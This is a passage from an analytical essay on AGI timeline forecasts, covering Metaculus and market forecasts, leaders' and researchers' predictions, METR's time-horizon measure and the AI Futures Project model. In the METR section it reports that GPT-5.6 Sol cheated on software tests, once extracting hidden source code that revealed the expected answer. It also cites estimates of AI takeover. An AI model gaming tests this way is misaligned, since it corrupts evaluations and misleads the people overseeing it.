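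| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | |
| 26 July 2026 | September 2027 or August 2028 | October 2032 |

The March 2026 figure comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and the rest come from Metaculus itself. Two saved copies of Metaculus's question list give conflicting 26 July forecasts for weakly general AI: 3 September 2027 and 23 August 2028. The later date fits the June figure much better, since the forecast of a crowd this size rarely moves by ten months in five weeks, but the conflict makes the change between June and July too uncertain to support any conclusion. All these forecasts predate the release of GPT-6 Astra, so they don't reflect any effect it had on forecasters' views.

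Both medians were later in summer 2026 than early in the record. The median date for weakly general AI moved back by almost 14 months in the 11 months between July 2025 and June 2026. This does not necessarily mean that forecasters became more pessimistic. In July 2025 they gave a 25% chance that somebody would announce such a system by late December. Nobody did, so they had to move that probability to later years even if they had learned nothing else.

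The size of this effect can be estimated by removing the probability that the July 2025 forecast placed before 20 June 2026, which is about 34% if probabilities are spread evenly within each interval. The median of the remainder is about May 2029. The crowd's actual median, as recorded by Metaculus, was June 2028, about eleven months earlier. Forecasters had therefore become more optimistic over the year, although their median date moved later.

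For the harder question, however, the median moved from April 2030 to June 2033 between February and October 2025, and by the same calculation the passage of time explains only about half of that shift. Forecasters did become more doubtful that year, though the date had moved earlier again by March 2026. Expected timelines have still shortened since 2020, when the site's median was about 50 years away.

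The weakly general question was still open in summer 2026, which is also strange because several of its tests looked easy for leading models by then. Someone still has to show one system passing all four tests, including an old Atari game, and an AI company gains little by arranging that. Some of the remaining wait may therefore be for a formal demonstration rather than for more capable models.

Forecasters on Metaculus compete for accuracy, which should encourage care. But the AGI question doesn't close until 2200, so many participants will never learn how accurate they were. Participants also get distracted. In October 2025, the factors that users had voted most important included a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an art university in Vienna.

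The titles of both Metaculus questions end with "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so an AGI that a company kept secret would not resolve either one. LEAP's definition is stricter because the system has to be commercially available. The forecast dates therefore depend partly on how long forecasters expect the first AGI to stay hidden or restricted. If companies start holding back their best systems for longer, the Metaculus and LEAP dates should move later even if the technology arrives on schedule.

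### Prediction markets

Bettors have a financial reason to be honest, and a market price can be read as a rough probability. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in January 2026 traders on the exchange Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030 at 40%, while Polymarket put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. TechBullion is a weak source for these figures. It also gives 2040 as the date for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but that date comes from only one form of the question, and the combined result was 2047.

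Even with accurate prices, the Kalshi figure would be hard to compare with the other forecasts. It covers only OpenAI, and the bet depends on who decides whether the company has succeeded, which the launch of GPT-6 Astra left in dispute.

Long waits distort prices too. Suppose a winning contract pays a dollar in four years and the exchange pays no interest. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only about 40 cents for the contract, even if she thought it had a 47% chance of winning. For now, these markets add little to what LEAP and Metaculus already provide.

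Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder Metaculus question but uses play money. Its "expected" year, 2036, is an average. A small chance of a very late date can make an average years later than the median, so this is consistent with a Metaculus median of 2032.

### What the public expects

LEAP's public sample is the best evidence here on how ordinary people's expectations compare with experts', because all the groups answered the same questions. The Institute's account of the spring survey includes no AGI date for the public, but the public's median date for eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The public also expected AI to have less effect on society by 2040.

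The public doesn't always give the slower forecast, however. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger, an economist who also works on LEAP, and his colleagues. They asked 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters about scenarios for 2030. The public and the AI experts gave more weight to rapid progress, towards something like AGI, than the superforecasters did.

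The most likely explanation is that the questions require different knowledge. To predict METR's measure, people need to know what it is and how fast it has been rising, and those who don't will tend to guess a distant year. People can judge a description of a future with very capable AI without that background, using what they have seen chatbots do. So the 2037 answer may reflect unfamiliarity with software benchmarks more than a considered belief that AI will progress slowly, and treating it as the public's date for AGI would be a mistake.

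Pollsters could ask the public directly for a date, but the result would depend heavily on how they counted people with no opinion. Suppose 20% of adults say AGI already exists, 20% expect it within ten years, 20% say later or never, and 40% don't know. Pollsters could accurately report that the median answer is "within ten years" if they exclude the last group, or that only a minority of adults expects AGI by then if they include it.

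Pollsters in September and October 2026 mostly asked whether AI is developing too fast and how dangerous it is. The answers are very weak evidence of when people expect AGI. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because she expects AGI in 2028 or, without thinking about AGI at all, because a chatbot has replaced the staff at her bank. If the share who say "too fast" rises after a month of alarming news, people may have become more worried without changing their view of when AGI will arrive. The polls can measure support for slowing AI down, which could affect when AGI arrives if governments act on it.

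The federal government now calls all AI "super intelligence", which creates another wording problem for American pollsters. A respondent who says that superintelligence is already here may mean a chatbot.

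## Predictions by company leaders and well-known researchers

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, about twenty years before the LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050. A few weeks later, several AI safety researchers warned that superintelligence might be only a year away. Predictions like these get far more attention than surveys, but few of the people who make them say what they mean by AGI or superintelligence, and fewer give a probability.

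| Who | When | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years away |
| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | Around 2030, possibly sooner |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 |
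| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 |
| Elon Musk | February 2026 | AI bypasses code | End of 2026 |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly in 12 to 18 months |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One-in-three chance within a year, without a slowdown |
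| Ajeya Cotra, METR | November 2026 | "Extreme superintelligence" | Within a year, on a naive reading of some evidence |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Andrej Karpathy, programmer and AI researcher | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | September 2026 | Human-level AI | No date; not through language models |
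| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Early 2026 | AGI | No date; near-term forecasts "widely off the mark" |

### Company leaders

Hassabis's forecast has moved earlier over time. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, which means late 2030 to late 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, near the early end of that range. The dates he gave *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October are earlier than the whole range. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer" and links his confidence partly to progress in agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

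In April, Hassabis had said that AI models don't keep learning from new experience, lose track of information during long tasks, and still make basic errors of logic. He thinks AGI requires fixing all three problems, so his October forecast implies that researchers will fix them within two or three years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. No outcome can prove this prediction wrong because it only says what could happen, so it's hard to learn much from it afterwards.

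In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for global cooperation and wanted AI companies to accept outside evaluators on their premises and coordinate the pace of progress. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since written a second part with a five-part plan for legislation. If companies and governments follow his advice, AGI will probably arrive later, so his view of the technology isn't enough to predict the date.

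OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Companies often set ambitious targets, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI sees a 50% chance of meeting it. An automated researcher could fall short of AGI, since it wouldn't have to be competent at law or accounting.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In February 2026, he predicted that AI would bypass code by the end of that year. Mowshowitz disagreed in *AI #156 Part 1*.

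The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Given the disagreement over GPT-6 Astra, two readers could look at the same models in December 2027 and reach opposite conclusions about whether the prediction came true.

### The warnings of November 2026

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to an interview published on 16 November. Christiano describes these systems as "much better than humans at almost everything", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

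Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance within a year leaves a two-in-three chance that it takes longer. If the chance stayed at one in three each year after that, the cumulative chance would reach 50% in the summer of 2028. That is close to Hassabis's earlier date, though Christiano means a much more capable system.

He reasons that AI is starting to automate AI research, as it has already automated parts of mathematics. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which introduces three lectures he gave that month, describes this leading to much faster gains within a year or two and perhaps, soon afterwards, to billions of AI agents that outperform the best people. In the lectures, he also estimates a chance of about 50% that AI takes over if people build it as fast and as easily as they can. This estimate has no date attached and is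 separate from the one-in-three figure.

Christiano has underestimated AI progress in the past. He lost a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another safety researcher, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 points that year, enough for gold. One bet is weak evidence, but it makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who always expects AI to arrive early.

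Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a well-known forecast in 2020 that centred on the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. In November 2026 she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing where a simple extrapolation leads, which is not necessarily what she expects.

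Mother Jones, which collected her remark and similar ones, calls a government overthrow by May 2027 an outlier view. Even among people who worry about AI takeover, most think the extreme risks are a few years off. The alarmed forecasters were largely reacting to the same new evidence, a METR report on research at Anthropic, so their agreement is much weaker support than separate findings would be. Cotra and Christiano are also married, according to the article. Alex Turner gave a similar date before the METR report came out, telling NDTV in October that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away.

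In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz agrees that 2027 could bring disaster but thinks people changed their forecasts too much after the METR report. He also warns against treating a risk as a certainty. If 2027 passes without disaster, he expects critics to say that the people who warned of one have been discredited, but he thinks those people should lose only a little credibility.

A calculation supports him. Suppose a reader thinks Christiano, who says one in three, and a sceptic, who says 2%, are equally likely to be the better forecaster. After a year without superintelligence, she should lower Christiano's chance of being the better forecaster only to about 40%, because both had said superintelligence probably wouldn't arrive. If it does arrive, she should raise his chance to about 94%.

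### Later dates and doubts

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the industry is wrong to rely on large language models. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, larger data centres won't bring AGI much closer, and the date depends on when somebody finds a better approach. He has put human-level AI about a decade away.

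Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also said AGI was a decade away, in an October 2025 interview with Patel titled *AGI is still a decade away*. He reasoned that agents lacked abilities an employer would expect of a worker, including the ability to keep learning. By December, according to Twyman in the personal blog *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, he had tried new coding agents and was writing that his profession "is being dramatically refactored". He was commenting on programming and gave no new date for AGI, but he had made his October forecast before using the tools that surprised him.

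Gary Marcus, who disputed in September that Astra was AGI, gives no date. His reason for doubt is that language models are too unreliable.

Ege Erdil gives the most precise of the later forecasts, a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His opponent in that debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance at more than 50%. Both men thought the gap was fairly small and that either figure was high enough to require a plan.

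Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he doesn't expect slow progress before then. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest computer game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Readers can check these predictions in a year, while most of the other people in the table made none that can be checked that soon.

Patel has moved towards the early dates. For a year and a half he has argued that AI models can't learn on the job as people do, and that this limits how much work they can take over. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because of recursive self-improvement. Karpathy and Hassabis also identify learning on the job as a missing ability,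 so much of the disagreement is about how soon researchers, or AI systems doing research, will develop it.

### The charge of hype

Critics say company leaders predict that AGI will arrive soon because such predictions are profitable. An investor who believes a company will soon automate most office work will value it far more highly than one who expects it to build a better search engine. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that safety campaigners who loudly claim AGI is close have also given AI companies free publicity. In his view, this made the companies "tremendously wealthy" from a promise they hadn't kept and encouraged governments to covet a technology that doesn't work reliably.

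The companies do have a financial motive. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and began trading on 19 November, three days after the Christiano interview came out. Mowshowitz noticed in *AI #192* that Anthropic told investors something different in the filing from what it says elsewhere, so readers who want to know what a company believes have reason to compare the two. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks only for himself.

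Yet some of these people are asking for measures that could cost AI companies money. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. Within weeks of Anthropic's filing, Amodei called for a slower pace. Marcus could reply that warning about a dangerously powerful product also advertises it, and that a slowdown binding every company might benefit the leading one. Motives are therefore a reason to check the claims, but they can't show whether the claims are true.

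Company leaders and their researchers see unreleased models, and the leaders also know how much computing power their company will have next year. This should help the leaders most in predicting the near future. It helps much less in predicting whether continual learning will take two years or ten to develop, which nobody inside a company knows either.

Hassabis has also said he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. He didn't say he had changed his dates for that purpose, but a speaker who wants people to prepare has a reason to mention the early end of his range. Listeners can't tell how much that has affected a headline such as "AGI by 2028".

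### Benjamin Todd's comparison

The best way to test the charge is to see whether company leaders' predictions came true. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tried this in October 2026 by comparing forecasts from the previous 18 months, including those that experts, superforecasters and the public had given to the LEAP panel, with what had happened since. He also graded his own predictions. The table below shows some of his results.

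| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
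| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026, not yet validated |

On the two benchmarks at the top, Todd had expected more progress than most forecasters, so their forecasts were even further below the actual results than his. He found that experts did better than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd judged that anyone who heard a leader promise something in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

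Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, steady progress would later take it from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but he had expected about 12%.

He has a stake in the finding that almost everyone was too cautious. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. The finding helps him answer those readers and suits a newsletter about AGI. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. In his favour, he admits the 7% on mathematics, a very bad miss, and says his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may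 prove too high.

Other evidence supports part of his conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants in a 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. But "almost everyone" is an overstatement. In a different survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research tasks and close for tests of computer use and programming. Only the median forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was badly off, at 20 percentage points too low.

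Sceptics made mistakes too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, but Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd also ranks AI 2027, a scenario that many readers found extreme, among the most accurate forecasts. But its co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress on their measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%.

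Company leaders do worse on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks well-known predictions. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about the mathematics Olympiad had come true. Musk, Amodei and Altman each missed with their predictions for 2025, which are in the table at the start of this section. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also missed when he said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

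The Ledger is a weak source. It names no author, relies on AI models to check its verdicts, and picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. It also judges predictions strictly. Altman, for example, wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger judged Hinton's prediction by whether radiologists lost their jobs, although part of his claim was about how well AI would read scans.

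Todd and the Ledger can both be right, because a leader who misses a deadline by four months fails by the Ledger's standard but is only a little too optimistic by Todd's. The predictions that Amodei and Altman missed were about how much real work AI would do, while most of Todd's examples are tests. Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks people in the industry were right that AI would improve very fast, but that the promised upheaval in growth and jobs hasn't come. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or output by now.

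In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that internal data from OpenAI and Google shows AI handling much shorter tasks in practice than benchmark trends suggest. Benchmark progress is therefore a poor guide to when AI will reach AGI, if AGI is defined as being able to do most people's jobs.

Musk's prediction is harder to defend as only a few months too early. AI had beaten people at some tasks by the end of 2025, but his claim was about intelligence as a whole, and nearly a year later researchers still disagreed about whether AI had reached the level of an ordinary professional.

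Todd's rule of thumb doesn't make the leaders' dates for AGI reliable either. It is based on short-term predictions, and it allows things to take up to three times as long as promised. Applied to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, it gives a range of two to nine years, or October 2028 to October 2035. The end of that range matches Karpathy's estimate, made in October 2025, that AGI was a decade away.

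## Forecasts built from trends in AI progress

Forecasters who extrapolate trends explain how they arrive at a date, which company leaders rarely do. They pick a measure of AI progress, estimate how fast it is growing, decide what level would count as the milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach it. Readers who disagree with one of those choices can change it and recalculate the date, which often moves by several years.

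The AI Futures Project is the best-known group that forecasts from trends in AI progress. On 10 November 2026 it said that AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, two of its forecasters had given median dates of January 2029 and January 2030 for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding.

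### METR's time horizon

Much of this work starts from a chart by METR. One Google DeepMind engineer called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The chart shows each leading model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure to describe AI ability in human terms.

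METR first finds out how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. For most of them, METR pays experts to try the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

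p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, so it is always shorter than h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

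The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends on the start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year.

Some of the recent fast growth in time horizons comes from the choice of tasks. METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or removed faulty ones. On the old collection, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper without any change in the models.

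METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, but it has run short of tasks hard enough for models to fail. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that would take at least eight hours, and had estimated the rest.

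Estimates were already highly uncertain below that limit. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of those months could have been a statistical artefact. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

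Cheating has also made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts. The higher figure is 4.6 doublings above the lower one, so at four months per doubling, this scoring decision changes the estimate by the equivalent of about 18 months of progress. METR didn't consider any of the values reliable.

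METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its tasks "nearly saturated", and on 20 November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Forecasters who rely on the time horizon therefore have to extrapolate from its least certain values.

### From a doubling time to a date

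To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster divides the target length by the current horizon, works out how many doublings that is, and multiplies by the doubling time. For example, growing from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. That takes between 13 and 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven. If the count starts in May 2026, when METR added Mythos to its chart, the horizon would reach a working month in about June 2027 or April 2028.

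Nobody knows whether a working month is the right target, or whether succeeding half the time is enough. An employer would want better odds. At an 80% success rate, METR put the same version of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the forecast has to start much further back:

| Target | Success rate | Doublings needed | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 50% | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
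| Working month | 80% | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Working year | 80% | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |

Every row uses the same model and the same chart, yet the waits run from just over one year to more than five.

The table also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. If each takes 10% more time than the last, seven take 38 months. If doubling times keep shrinking by 10%, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite on a definite date. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have such a horizon. Forecasters call growth with shrinking doubling times "superexponential" and disagree about whether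 it has begun.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model that adds factors the simple calculation leaves out, including limits on computing power and AI's contribution to AI research. The model simulates the leading AI company. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train the company's best AI multiplied by the efficiency of the company's software. The company can increase effective compute by buying chips or finding better algorithms. This produces a more capable AI, which does more of the research and makes the software even more efficient.

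The first milestone in the simulation is the automated coder. When it arrives, the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, but people still decide which experiments to run.

Those decisions depend on what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Taste matters more once AI writes all the code, because computing power still limits the company's experiments. The forecasters estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. When AI matches the taste of the best researchers, the company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It would then rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human team without AI.

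After SAR, the simulation continues to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's threshold for AGI, and then to superintelligence. How quickly these stages follow depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The TED-AI dates are less reliable than the SAR dates because the model tracks skill at AI research and converts it only very roughly into general ability.

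Many of the inputs are guesses, so the forecasters give each one a range, run the simulation many times with different values, and count how often each milestone arrives by each date. They then adjust the result using their own judgement.

### Where to put the finish line

One input to the simulation is how much effective compute an automated coder requires. At first, the group estimated this by extending the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached a length that seemed sufficient.

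Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the paper on time horizons, criticised the AI Futures Model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One of the model's 33 parameters sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that the time horizon is defined well enough for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely.

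The forecasters largely agreed. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An engineer without AI has an uplift of 1x, so subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI. If uplift is 1.5x, the gain is 0.5. To reach 10x, the gain has to grow 18-fold, to 9, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months.

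Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, estimated in August that coding uplift was 2x, that the gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. Those figures give May 2028. But measurements of the starting point vary a lot, and the date is sensitive to them:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Date of 20x uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
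| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4x | Average in an Anthropic staff survey in April | September 2027 |

METR thought its own result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Uplift is therefore harder to measure than time horizons, but it is still a better basis for forecasts, because a 20x uplift has a fairly clear meaning for a company, unlike a time horizon of 2,000 hours.

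The third method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends, for example, on how much computing power a company reserves for paying customers.

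Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him more confident. It should probably have made him only slightly more confident, because he chose the inputs for all three himself. The group also acknowledges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

### The forecasts from April 2025 to August 2026

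The group first became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. The title led many readers to think the group expected superintelligence in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been the single most likely year when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

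The team had said much the same at the time. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by co-author Scott Alexander, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Other members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team expected slower progress in about four cases out of five.

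The December 2025 model moved the group's dates for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because it corrected flaws in the previous model rather than because of new evidence about AI. The previous model ignored diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of research also doubled the speed of progress throughout the simulation. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding.

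The dates then moved earlier twice:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| After the new model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. At his new doubling time, that change alone removes about six months from a simple extrapolation, but it was a judgement about what the milestone requires and could not have been derived from measurements.

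The August changes were smaller and came with the new methods. The group also clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Before then, some of the forecasters had assumed this and others hadn't thought much about it. For a reader who expects regulation or a voluntary pause, all the August dates would therefore be later.

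The three August forecasters shared a model but not a view of how far to trust it:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland set his dates later than the model's because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and AI companies could run short of good training data. He had done the same with the model behind *AI 2027*, forecasting 2030 for a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder when the model gave December 2028. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%. The three men nearly agree on how soon an automated coder could come, but their latest dates differ by forty years.

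### The November 2026 update

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project rewrote its forecasts five days later.

The group first calculated how much of the speed-up comes from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's central figure was 1.9x. The extra speed is therefore 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is a bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which more productive employees don't create.

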